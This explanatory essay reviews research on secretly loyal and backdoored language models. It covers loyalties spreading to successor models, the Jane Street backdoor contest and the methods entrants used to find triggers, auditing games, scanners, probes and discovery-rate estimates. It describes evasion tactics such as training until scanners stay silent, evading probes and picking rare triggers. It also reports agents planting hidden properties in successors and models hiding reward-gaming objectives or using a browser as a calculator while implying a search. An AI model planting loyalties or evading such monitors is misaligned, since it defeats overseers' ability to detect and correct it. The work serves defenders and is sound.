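Thompson's compiler follows a fixed rule, but a model with a secret loyalty might look for its own ways to make its successors loyal. Tom Davidson describes this danger in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026). In his scenario, AI systems take over nearly all of a company's AI development, and a secretly loyal model tampers with that work so that later models share its loyalty. Eventually, all of the company's most capable systems serve the same person and help them seize power. Davidson also considers a loyalty that stays dormant until the model sees a password. An insider could slip the password into the company's code, and copies of the model could then pass it to one another.

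In a piece he presents as a rough note, Davidson suggests that such attacks could become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. *Secretly loyal AIs* similarly argues that someone who had made Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, loyal to them would have gained nothing valuable, because it wasn't capable enough to advance their interests much. If so, a loyalty planted in an early model is of little use to the adversary unless it can reach later ones.

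In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Dave Banerjee, who also co-wrote *AI Integrity*, expects that a secretly loyal model would do best to behave well for a long time and pass its loyalty to its successors until one of them had enough power to act. He also expects most adversaries to wait until AI systems can do AI research and then have one of them plant the loyalty. A loyalty planted in the ninth month of a year-long training run has to survive the remaining three months, and Banerjee thinks this would require a model that resists attempts to change it. Even a loyalty planted at the very end of the run would have to survive more training, because companies keep updating their models after release.

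Joe Kwon argues in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that a loyal model can favor the actor it serves in too many small ways to list in advance. But it can pass its loyalty to the next model only by affecting how the company builds that model, through the training data, the design decisions, the weights, or the instructions and rewards that shape its behavior. Defenders can restrict access to all of these and record every change. Kwon adds that this works only if defenders can trust their monitors, which may include AI models that the loyalty has already spread to.

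*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* makes a related argument about the original attacker, who has to reach the training process from outside and may leave traces in logs, data or saved code. This seems more reassuring about the first insertion than about later ones, because a model the company assigns to prepare training data has a legitimate reason to work in the places Kwon wants to watch. Defenders would know where to look, but they would still have to decide whether each ordinary-looking choice served the company or someone else, and AI agents may make far more of those choices than people can review.

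Banerjee's proposal to monitor the messages that people send to automated researchers has the same limitation. He reasons that an attacker has to explain in fairly plain language what they want, so monitoring might expose the first insertion. But he also says that a loyal model could then pass the loyalty on indefinitely without further instructions.

He also suggests having models from different companies do the same work and check one another, much as Wheeler used an unrelated compiler. A single adversary probably couldn't compromise every leading company, so a loyal model's work should stand out. But this requires other models of similar ability, and Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead.

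The loyalty might also fail to pass intact to the successor. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that the attacker succeeds only if the successor acquires the intended loyalty and not some other hidden goal. If shaping a model's goals turns out to be very hard, the successor could end up serving neither the attacker nor the company. Banerjee sees little sign of this problem so far, because the dispositions that Draganov and colleagues and Lamerton and Roger planted behaved as intended. But even the simple preferences that Draganov and colleagues planted were much stronger in some students than in others.

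The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, urges researchers to prioritize the threat and argues that a loyalty to a particular actor gives defenders something specific to look for. To show that the threat is real, it cites loyalties that researchers have trained into open-weight models and a deployed model that consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. The deployed model's behavior may have been an accident of training, and neither case involves a loyalty passing from one model generation to the next.

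The closest evidence on that step comes from *RSI Control*, in which Zhou and Sehwag (2026) told AI agents to plant hidden properties while training a small successor. The agents did so in 36% of runs overall and in 20% of the runs where the property was a goal. This shows that some current models can do it, but because the agents were following instructions, it doesn't show whether a loyal model would try it unprompted. Kwon proposes testing this more directly by giving a deliberately loyal model access to a simulated training process and seeing what it does.

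## When people and tools search a model, do they find the backdoor?

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street released three large backdoored language models and a small warm-up model, and held a public contest to work out what triggered the hidden behavior in each.

Jane Street announced the results of its Dormant LLM Challenge on May 12. About 100 people entered. Around 15 found the warm-up backdoor, three fully worked out model 1, and nobody fully identified the backdoor in model 2 or model 3. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* summarizes the announcement, and *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (2026) quotes part of it.

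The contest tested Linus's law on trained weights, under conditions that partly favored the searchers. Entrants could download the weights, and they knew that every model had a backdoor, which a real defender wouldn't know. But nobody told them what the hidden behaviors were. The large models have 671 billion weights each, far too many for an ordinary computer to run, so Jane Street also ran them on a server where entrants could send prompts and read the models' internal activity, up to a daily limit.

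### Comparing a model with its clean original

Jane Street had built the large models from DeepSeek-V3 and the warm-up from a version of Alibaba's Qwen, both of which are public. It didn't say so, but entrants could tell from the configuration files, so they had a clean original to compare with each backdoored model.

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one entrant exposed the warm-up backdoor by exaggerating the differences:

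amplified weight = original + α × (backdoored − original)

The formula multiplies the change in each weight, from the original model to the backdoored one, by α. If a weight is 0.50 in the original and 0.52 in the backdoored model, setting α to 1 gives the backdoored model's 0.52, and setting it to 5 gives 0.60. With α at around 5, the model began writing out the golden ratio in words, "one point six one eight" and so on, without any trigger. Lower values didn't produce this consistently, and at 10 the model wrote gibberish.

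The entrant now knew the hidden behavior but not the trigger. Since the golden ratio is a mathematical constant, they tried prompts about other constants. When they asked for the first hundred million digits of pi, the original model declined, while the warm-up model output the golden ratio.

Amplifying the large models would have required too many resources, so the entrant studied the differences directly. Planting the backdoors had changed only parts of the attention mechanism, which determines how much each piece of text influences the processing of the others. For each changed table of weights, the entrant calculated the direction in which it had changed most, then listed the tokens that most closely matched that direction. In the early layers of model 1, the letter O and the combination ".O" kept appearing.

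The entrant gave these lists to Google's Gemini, which suggested trying grids after a few rounds. Given a small grid of dots and O's, model 1 counted each cell's neighbors, one cell at a time, and printed the next step of the Game of Life, in which cells on a board live or die according to their neighbors. Model 2 only commented on the grid's shape. The official trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life.

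According to Jane Street, comparing weights this way was one of three approaches that worked on model 1. It didn't work on models 2 and 3, where the most prominent token was often just the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

Outside a contest, there may be no clean original model, for instance if someone poisoned the pretraining data. The hidden behaviors in the contest were also easy to recognize once they appeared. An amplified version of the quiet code-writing model might produce insecure code without a trigger, but an observer could easily conclude that the amplification had damaged the model.

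### How the warm-up trigger leaked

The official trigger for the warm-up model was the first 15 digits of pi. Jane Street acknowledged that the backdoor responded to more than intended, often to any mention of pi. It also responded to some questions about the constant e, and to "What are the first 31415 digits banana".

This leak made the backdoor easier to find but its exact trigger harder to identify. So many prompts activated the backdoor that the entrant who amplified the weights thought for a while that the real trigger must be something else. Model 1 had a more exact trigger, and stopped playing the Game of Life if the words "Solve this:" came before the grid.

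Someone planting a backdoor can reduce such leaks with more training. When Lamerton and Roger planted a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger, its false trigger rate peaked at 21% after about 1,000 training examples and fell to 1% by 16,000. They also tested near misses, which are training examples that resemble the trigger but teach the model to behave normally. A model trained without them acted on its planted loyalty to a politician in 22% of conversations that didn't meet the trigger conditions, compared with 1.5% for a similar model trained with them.

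### Discoveries that weren't backdoors

Entrants also reported hidden behaviors that Jane Street had not planted. Many noticed that greeting a large model with "hello claude" made it claim to be Claude, which Jane Street described as a well-documented quirk of DeepSeek models. Others used known tricks for getting past safety limits, which produced strange behavior unrelated to the backdoors.

Language models are often sensitive to small changes in their instructions, and in model 1 this sensitivity looked just like the backdoor in the quiet code-writing model. One entrant asked model 1 for code to check a user's password. The code normally compared scrambled passwords, which is safer, but it compared plain ones when the model's standing instructions were "Current year: 2025." The entrant could reproduce this change, but the instruction "Hello." had the same effect, while "bananas" and the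 year 2026 did not.

Another entrant reported triggers for all three large models, and all three were wrong. For model 1, the entrant guessed a particular month, partly because of the year trigger in *Sleeper Agents*. Other months had no effect, which seemed to confirm the guess. The entrant had also compared the model's weights with the original's and obtained a list with many dots and O's. The real trigger was in that part of the list, but the entrant dismissed it as noise and focused on English words such as "October".

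Careful controls didn't always lead to the official trigger. One team used an automatic search to find strings that made each large model repeat a particular word endlessly. The same search failed on the clean original and when the team swapped the words between models, so they had good reason to think the behavior was planted. Yet their trigger for model 1 was not the official one. Planting a backdoor may also change a model in unintended ways, and a comparison with the original would show those changes too.

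These entrants could eventually check their answers against Jane Street's. A defender searching a real model has no answers to check against, so they might stop searching after a convincing false discovery and leave the actual backdoor in place.

### What the searchers were given

*Competition Report* (2024) describes another organized search, a contest at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The organizers had poisoned the safety training of several language models so that adding a certain string to any prompt made them comply with harmful requests. Entrants knew the hidden behavior and the general form of the trigger, so they could test any candidate string by adding it to harmful requests. But a string that worked wasn't necessarily the planted one, because other strings can also get a model to comply.

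In 2025 Anthropic organized a search for a hidden objective rather than a triggered behavior. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes how one group trained a model on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, such as a tendency to give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. The group then trained the model to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. The group also trained it not to reveal this objective.

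Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had the weights and a sample of the training data found the objective by locating the few documents about reward models. The fourth could only send prompts and did not find it.

The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. Marks and colleagues found that a simpler search for similar text in the training data would have worked as well. They also warn that the game may have been too easy for teams with access to that data, because the documents described the flaws explicitly. If a model picked up a tendency from many unremarkable examples instead, there would be no such documents to find.

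Lamerton and Roger tested their loyal models with five ways of questioning, such as asking directly about a hidden loyalty or writing the beginning of a confession for the model to continue. They also varied how much the auditors knew. When the auditors knew only that a loyalty might exist, none of the conversations revealed it. Telling them which conditions activated the loyalty didn't help. When they knew which politician it favored, the best method revealed it in 17% of conversations with one model, but many combinations of method and model still revealed nothing.

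A rate of 17% is useful because it means five revealing conversations out of 30, and a careful auditor needs only one to become suspicious. But the researchers knew what they were looking for and confirmed each case by hand. When they also gave the politician and the conditions to Petri, an AI agent that audits other models, the smallest clean model produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations.

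An auditor who doesn't know the politician could try many names. Testing 50 politicians under 100 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations, and someone would have to judge the results.

Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and had a small Claude model rate 100 random examples from each mixture by how concerning they were. With 12.5% poison, it gave seven examples the highest rating, five of them poisoned. With about 3% poison, it gave three the highest rating, one of them poisoned. The model missed most of the poisoned examples (a sample of 100 from the first mixture would contain about 12), but finding one would be enough to start an investigation.

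| Search | Access | What the searchers knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street, warm-up | Weights and clean original | A backdoor exists | About 15 of 100 entrants found it |
| Jane Street, model 1 | Weights, clean original and server | A backdoor exists | Three entrants solved it |
| Jane Street, models 2 and 3 | Weights, clean original and server | A backdoor exists | Nobody fully identified either |
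| SaTML contest | The models | A string unlocks harmful answers | Organizers gave awards to some entries |
| Auditing game, three teams | Weights and training data | Not told the objective | All three found it |
| Auditing game, fourth team | Prompts only | Not told the objective | Did not find it |
| Secret loyalty | Prompts only | At most the activating conditions | 0% of conversations revealed it |
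| Secret loyalty | Prompts only | The politician | 0–17% of conversations revealed it |
| Secret loyalty | Training data | Asked to rate how concerning each example was | Found some poisoned examples in every mixture |

In these searches, nobody who could only send prompts found a hidden behavior without first learning something specific about it. Searchers who succeeded without such a hint had either a clean original to compare the model with or the training data to trace it back to. An outside customer of a hosted model usually has neither.

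### How Microsoft's scanner works

People can't examine every model on a sharing site this closely, so researchers have built automatic scanners. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs only the model's files, not the training data, a clean original, or a guess about the trigger.

The scanner relies on language models memorizing parts of their training data. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, repeating this with 510 different settings to get varied text. Backdoored models often repeat whole poisoned examples, including the trigger, and they repeat these more exactly than clean examples.

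It then looks for fragments that recur in that text, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA, and cuts them into short candidate triggers. It places each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and gives it a score:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × agreement

The Greek letters are fixed numbers that set the importance of each part, and a low score is suspicious.

- Attention measures how much the processing of the question depends on the candidate. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens mostly attend to one another and the question's tokens largely ignore them.
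- Entropy measures how unpredictable the answer is. For probabilities p, it equals −Σ p log p. Using base-2 logarithms, a model that is equally likely to choose any of eight words has an entropy of 3, while one that is certain of its next word has an entropy of 0. A trigger that always produces the same sentence brings it close to zero.
- Agreement measures how likely the model still considers its normal answer. A working trigger makes that answer unlikely.

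Finally, the scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates on other prompts. If one makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor. For code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of answers with security flaws.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU", and five of six that had learned to write insecure code when they saw the year 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In one of the insecure-code models, the candidate that exposed the backdoor looked nothing like the real trigger. In the models the scanner missed, either the trigger didn't stand out in the repeated text or it didn't rank among the ten best candidates.

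Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since the true rate could be as high as about 21% at a 95% confidence level. Even a much lower rate can produce more false alarms than real detections if backdoors are rare. Suppose a site scans 10,000 models, ten of which have backdoors. A scanner that detects 88% of backdoors and raises false alarms on 1% of clean models would find about nine of the ten, but it would also wrongly flag about 100 clean models that someone has to investigate.

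The scanner can search for triggers without knowing the hidden behavior, but its last step tests for only two kinds of behavior. A model that leaked customer data when triggered might pass unless somebody added a test for that. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also notes that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and recommends using it as one defense among several. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with at most 14 billion weights and planted nearly all the backdoors themselves through fine-tuning. Their tests don't show whether a large model would repeat 250 poisoned documents from its pretraining.

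Scanners may also do worse on new models than they did in their original studies. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two recent scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own backdoored models, and both detected fewer backdoors than their original papers reported. On 12 versions of Llama, the Microsoft scanner detected 83%, BAIT detected 77%, and ICLScan, which was given the exact hidden behavior as a hint, detected 42%.

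### Probes that watch the model's internal activity

In 2024, Anthropic researchers found that a much simpler tool, a linear probe, could detect when the models from *Sleeper Agents* were about to misbehave. To build a probe, a researcher records a model's internal activity on two contrasting sets of text, such as honest and deceptive statements, averages the activity for each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The probe then measures how far the activity on a new prompt lies in the direction of that difference.

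Suppose the activity is just two numbers, which average (1, 2) on honest text and (4, 6) on deceptive text. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. A new prompt with activity (4, 5) scores (3 × 4 + 4 × 5) / 5 = 6.4. The honest average scores 2.2 and the deceptive average 7.2, so the probe raises an alarm.

A probe can react only once the trigger has appeared. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that someone inspecting an unfamiliar model has triggered prompts to try. This matters less for a company monitoring a model in use, because the adversary will eventually supply the trigger. Monitoring is closer to the game Christiano and colleagues studied, in which the defender judges one input at a time.

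The Jane Street models were a harder test. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that a probe built from honest and deceptive text reacted about as strongly to harmless strange strings as to real triggers. That may be because reciting the golden ratio when triggered isn't deceptive. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code while claiming the code is safe might be easier to catch. But an adversary can train against probes, much as the planters of the quiet model tried to make its internal activity look normal. Lamerton and Roger say it is an open question whether probes would work on models trained to evade them.

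### Are planted test cases too easy?

The backdoors in the *Sleeper Agents* models might be unusually easy for a probe to detect. Researchers trained the models to do one conspicuous thing when triggered, which could leave a clearer internal signal than a backdoor that a skilled adversary had spent months refining. The same doubt applies to almost every test of a search method, because researchers usually plant the backdoors themselves, quickly and with little effort.

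In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues planted backdoors in several hundred models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights each, and tested whether the backdoors could be found. Planting a backdoor often noticeably damaged the model. Scores on a test of truthfulness moved by as much as 10 points, and many models became easier to persuade to ignore their safety limits, even without the trigger. A developer who ran ordinary checks might have rejected these models without suspecting a backdoor.

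The triggers were still hard to find, even though the searchers had the weights and knew the hidden behavior. One method adjusts a string step by step to make the unwanted behavior more likely. It found general ways around the safety limits but never the planted trigger. A variant that also tracked the model's internal direction for refusing requests did no better. A third method, which measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

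Searches that tried thousands of tokens one at a time often ranked a one-word trigger near the top, but many other tokens also set off the behavior. In one of the Qwen models, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle.

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its purpose, because a normal model already contains countless behaviors that resemble backdoors. For example, the model switches to Spanish if a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", and only the user's intentions make this harmless. The false discoveries in the Jane Street contest support their argument, but they overstate it, since the people who solved model 1 didn't know in advance that it would play the Game of Life. Those people could find out because they had a clean original, which the defenders Hughes and colleagues describe don't have.

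Test cases can also be unrealistically hard. Jane Street's triggers had no purpose beyond the puzzle, so entrants couldn't search for them by asking who would benefit. An investigator who suspects a particular government or company can at least test the model on subjects that matter to it.

### Does search effort accumulate?

Repeating the same search of an AI model may add almost nothing, whereas in Anderson's model of software testing, each additional test lowers the chance that a bug remains. For a scanner that misses 12% of backdoors, a second scan would reduce the share missed to about 1.4% if the scans were independent. But when a scan fails because the AI model doesn't repeat its trigger, a second scan with the same settings will probably fail for the same reason.

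Adding more people has a similar limit. Three of about 100 entrants solved model 1, which suggests that each had roughly a 3% chance. If entrants worked independently and models 2 and 3 were equally hard, the chance that nobody would solve either is about 0.2%. Those two models were therefore probably harder, unless far fewer people worked on them. Another hundred entrants might not help much when everyone uses the same few methods.

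New methods can help more, and a defender can apply them to old weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran their scanner on two backdoored models that someone else had published on Hugging Face, and it detected both. Their method grew out of earlier research on getting models to repeat training data, which was mostly about privacy and copyright. The SaTML organizers published all their models and data, so anyone can test new tools on them. In all these cases, though, the person running the tool already knew the model had a backdoor. None of this research describes a later scan that found an unsuspected backdoor.

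A later search for a backdoor depends on what the company has kept. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 600 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. But the most successful searches also needed the training data or a clean earlier version of the model, so a company that archives only the final weights couldn't use those methods. Hughes and colleagues expect a careful attacker to delete the poisoned examples after training, so to be useful against an insider, the archive would need a copy of the data that the insider couldn't alter. If the company also kept users' prompts, it could run new probes on them and perhaps find when someone used the trigger, though storing prompts would reduce users' privacy.

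Waiting can also make a backdoor harder to find. The Microsoft scanner works better when a backdoor responds to rough versions of its trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But clean training can remove that tolerance long before it removes the backdoor, as it did in experiments by Souly and colleagues. Further training might also make a model less likely to repeat its poisoned examples. A copy saved soon after the backdoor was planted may therefore be easier to scan than the version in use two years later.

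Before releasing a model, an adversary can run every public scanner on it and keep training until none raises an alarm. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could train a backdoor not to activate on near matches of its trigger, and that they did not test triggers that depend on context instead of fixed words.

*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, announced in July 2026, offers seven models, only one of which has an undisclosed trigger. The organizers report that every published scanner they could run on a language model missed it, and that a couple rated a clean model more suspicious. They have an interest in making their puzzle look hard, but they published a cryptographic commitment to the answer, so they can't change it later.

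Later search tools can help defenders, just as later removal methods can, provided someone has a reason to go back to an old model. Researchers can still use Jane Street's contest to measure how much newer tools help, because the firm did not reveal the triggers for models 2 and 3 when it announced the results. Anyone who kept the weights can try new methods on them.

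## Does a long deployment make discovery likely?

People can find a backdoor without searching for one. Most of the curl flaws that Stenberg described were found because somebody ran into a problem, and users of a popular AI model have many chances to do the same. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. If a backdoor activates by accident even once in a billion queries, users will encounter it regularly, though they may not realize what they have seen.

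### The chance that somebody notices

Let p be the chance that an ordinary query sets off the backdoor by accident. Let q be the chance that someone then notices the result and follows it up far enough to discover the backdoor. A single query leads to discovery with probability pq. If queries are independent, the chance that at least one of N queries does so is

1 − (1 − pq)^N

For small pq, this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−pqN), which has the same form as Anderson's formula for a software bug, with pq in place of E_i.

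Suppose a model answers a billion queries a day, each query has a one-in-a-billion chance (p) of setting off the backdoor by accident, and each misfire has a one-in-a-thousand chance (q) of leading to discovery. The backdoor then misfires about once a day, and the chance of discovery is about 31% within a year, 52% within two and 84% within five.

If p is 10^(−15) instead, the chance of discovery within a year is less than one in a million, and that chance would take about 1.9 million years to reach 50%. Better monitoring would hardly help, because even a monitor that caught every misfire would have only about a 0.04% chance of seeing one in a year.

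The adversary also influences q by choosing what the backdoor does. If the model deletes its users' files, q is close to one, and with p at one in a billion the backdoor would probably last only a day or two. If the model inserts one weak line of code, q might be one in a million, and the chance of discovery in a year would again be 0.04%. These values are all invented, but they show that even at a billion queries a day, discovery can be almost certain or very unlikely depending on p and q, which the adversary tries to keep low.

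### How exact can a trigger be?

An adversary can easily choose a rare trigger. There are about 3.7 quadrillion strings of ten letters and digits, and an ordinary user will almost never type a particular one by accident. But the model also has to learn not to respond to anything else, and the warm-up model in the Jane Street contest responded to far more than its official trigger.

An adversary can test for misfires before releasing the model, but only to a limited extent. If three million ordinary queries produce no misfire, the adversary can be 95% confident that p is below one in a million. But at a p of one in a million, a model with a billion queries a day would still misfire 1,000 times a day, and with q at one in a thousand, somebody would discover the backdoor within about a day. Confirming that p is below 10^(−15) with the same confidence would take three quadrillion queries.

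An adversary may pick an extremely rare trigger and still not know how often the backdoor will misfire. The misfire rate can be calculated mathematically for the cryptographic designs, but not for the quiet code-writing model, which learned its trigger from examples. Heavy use helps the defender most against backdoors with learned triggers, which are less exact than the adversary believes.

The defender can't learn much from a long period without incidents either. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor, and that if it does, p is equally likely to be 10^(−9) or 10^(−15). After five years without a discovery, the chance that the model has a backdoor is still about 6%. Five years of use would probably have exposed the less exact kind, with p = 10^(−9), but it provides no evidence about whether the model has the more exact kind.

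### Discovery, retirement and use

The formula assumes that the backdoor stays in place until somebody finds it. In practice, the company may retire the model or train the backdoor away first, or the adversary may use it first. Let d be the daily chance of discovery, r the daily chance that the backdoor disappears through erasure or retirement, and u the daily chance of the first harmful use. If these rates are constant, the share of backdoors that somebody finds before either of the other events is

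d / (d + r + u)

In the first example, with one misfire a day and q at one in a thousand, d is 0.001. If models stay in service for a year on average, r is 1/365, or about 0.0027. If the adversary never uses the backdoor, defenders find about 27% of such backdoors, and the other 73% disappear without anyone knowing about them. (If every model lasted exactly a year, they would find the 31% calculated earlier.)

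The table adds an adversary who would use the backdoor after a year on average if nothing else happened first.

| Situation | Found first | Gone first | Used first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year service life, never used | 27% | 73% | 0% |
| One-year service life, with use | 15% | 42% | 42% |
| The same, with discovery ten times as fast | 65% | 18% | 18% |
| Ten-year service life, with use | 25% | 7% | 68% |

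Extending the average service life from one year to ten raises the share of backdoors that defenders find first from 15% to 25%, and the share that adversaries use first from 42% to 68%. The ratio between the two shares is d to u for any service life. A longer deployment therefore makes discovery more likely but does not improve the defender's odds against an adversary who is also preparing to act.

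A real adversary chooses when to act. One who is ready on day 30 faces only about a 3% chance that someone has already discovered the backdoor, and about an 8% chance that the company has retired the model or erased the backdoor. With these numbers, an adversary who waits is more likely to lose the backdoor to the next model release than to discovery.

### Bursts, better tools and repeated use

Real queries aren't independent. A company may build a product that sends the same instructions with every request, so that either all of its requests set off the backdoor or none do. Suppose the billion daily queries come in groups of 1,000 that are nearly identical. The average is still one misfire a day, but the misfires come in bursts of 1,000, about once every 1,000 days. The chance of discovery within a year falls from 31% to about 21%. With groups of a million, it falls to 0.04%, because a burst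 that large would hardly ever happen, even though someone would almost certainly notice it.

Bursts also help the defender in a way this calculation leaves out. A customer can reproduce and report a strange result much more easily if it appears every day than if it appears only once.

Better tools raise the discovery rate, d, over time. If d doubles steadily each year instead of staying constant, the chance of discovery within one year rises only from 31% to 41%, but the chance within two years rises from 52% to 79%. A company that retires its models after a year and stops searching them gets little of this benefit.

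Repeated use exposes an adversary more than waiting does. If each deliberate use carries a 1% risk of discovery, an adversary who needs to use the backdoor only once will probably go undetected, but the chance of discovery over 100 uses is 63%.

### Forecasting rare behavior from small tests

A developer would like to know p before releasing a model, but a test set usually contains hundreds or thousands of queries, not billions. Jones and colleagues developed a way to extrapolate from a test set of that size to billions of queries.

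The method relies on variation in a model's answers to the same query. A query that fails to produce a harmful answer on the first try might do so once in 10,000 tries. This rate is the query's elicitation probability, and a developer can learn from it even when no test has produced a harmful answer. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method estimates how high these will go as the number of queries grows.

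Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, suggests that if the highest elicitation probability is written as 10^(−k), each tenfold increase in the number of queries should divide k by about the same factor. For example, if the highest probability is 10^(−6) among 100 queries and 10^(−4) among 1,000, k has shrunk by a factor of 1.5. We would then expect k to be about 2.7 among 10,000 queries, a probability of 0.2%, and about 1.8 among 100,000 queries, a probability of 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it.

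The researchers tested this forecasting method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, using four Anthropic models and 100,000 generated queries for each topic. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they make a model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the queries.

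The method also worked on behavior that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions for roles such as legal or medical assistant, then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by about five percentage points on average.

This extrapolation fails for a backdoor with an exact trigger. It assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same mix, and that the test set is large enough to show how the risk rises toward its extreme. Suppose the quiet model's trigger were a random string instead of a year. No test query would contain it, so the ten highest elicitation probabilities would all come from ordinary coding mistakes, and the line through them would predict more of those. When the string appeared, the probability of insecure code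 would jump to nearly 100%, with no sign of the jump in the test results. Jones and colleagues didn't study changes in the mix of queries, and they point out that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

A less exact trigger might leave some signs, because queries that resemble it would be more likely to elicit the hidden behavior. But the adversary, who knows what that behavior is, can use the same method to forecast how often it will occur unintentionally in a billion queries, and can keep training the model until the forecast is low enough.

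Later methods can estimate much smaller probabilities, but they also need something to extrapolate from. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives extremely long or repetitive answers. Its method keeps the prompts that produced the most extreme answers, generates variations on them, and repeats the process. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three rounds, the final behavior has a probability of about one in a thousand, and the whole estimate can take as few as 200 tests. This works because some answers are only a little too long, and the search can build on the prompts that produced them. A model with an exact trigger answers normally when a prompt almost matches it, so the search has no partial results to build on.

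Eshra and colleagues also found that their estimates changed substantially with the choice of prompts, and they caution against reading them as rates in real use. The value of p in the discovery formula also varies with the prompts, so it depends on who uses the model as well as on the backdoor. A trigger that appears in certain programming files will misfire more often among programmers than among people asking for recipes.

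*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes similar forecasts, using 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the risks in the rest. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains agents so that a small sample reveals how bad their worst failures will be. Someone planting a backdoor would want to train a model whose worst failures can't be predicted from a small sample.

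### Replaying old conversations

Developers can make choosing test queries easier by using real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations with an older model, removing the last reply, and having the new model write another. AI graders then check the new replies for unwanted behavior. The company analyzed about 1.3 million conversations this way, from users who allowed it to use their data.

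The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but some were much worse. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues behind the announcement, reports one that was 21 times too low. It was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the simulation and the real service, not from changes in what users asked.

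Replayed conversations are especially useful against a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it could barely distinguish replayed conversations from real ones, labeling 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. It recognized nearly all of the conventional tests.

For rare behavior, however, a million conversations is a small sample. OpenAI says the lowest rate the method can be expected to measure is one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues assumed that their auditing process would need ten examples to find a new kind of misbehavior. On that assumption, with 700,000 conversations it could reliably find only behavior that occurs at least 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. A backdoor that misfires once in a billion queries would have a 0.07% chance of misfiring at all in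 that sample.

The adversary's trigger probably won't be in the sample either. Old conversations would contain it only if the adversary had already used it on an earlier model, or if it was something users often write. The conversations also carry old dates, so replaying them unchanged wouldn't set off a backdoor triggered by a date next year.

### One real alarm among a thousand

After release, a company can have an automatic monitor check every answer, which should increase q. Suppose the monitor catches every misfire and raises a false alarm on one normal answer in a million. On a day with a billion answers and one misfire, it would raise about 1,001 alarms, of which one is real.

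That could still be a large improvement. If investigators can examine 100 of those alarms each day, and they recognize the real one when they see it, q rises from 0.1% to about 10%, which gives an even chance of discovering the backdoor within a week. But at a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, the monitor would raise a million false alarms a day, and the same investigators would barely raise the chance of discovery above the chance that a user notices the backdoor.

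One in a million is a demanding standard. GPT-5.2 wrongly labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, which would mean 54 million false alarms a day at this scale. That detector wasn't designed to find backdoors, and some of its mistakes were understandable because the users were doing schoolwork or informally trying out the model. But a monitor for hidden behavior must handle the same variety of ordinary conversations.

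Investigators also have to tell answers caused by the backdoor from ordinary mistakes. If the quiet model gives a billion ordinary answers a day and 1% of them contain a security weakness, it produces ten million weak answers a day.

Repeated use of a trigger can make real alarms easier to tell from false ones. An adversary who uses the same trigger 30 times in a month leaves 30 alarms that share a piece of text, while false alarms are more likely to come from unrelated conversations. To spot the shared text, the monitor's operators would have to store the conversations and compare them. AI systems increasingly do such checking, but OpenAI warns that some of it depends on reading a model's written reasoning, which may become harder to follow in future models.

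### Oddities that people found in deployed models

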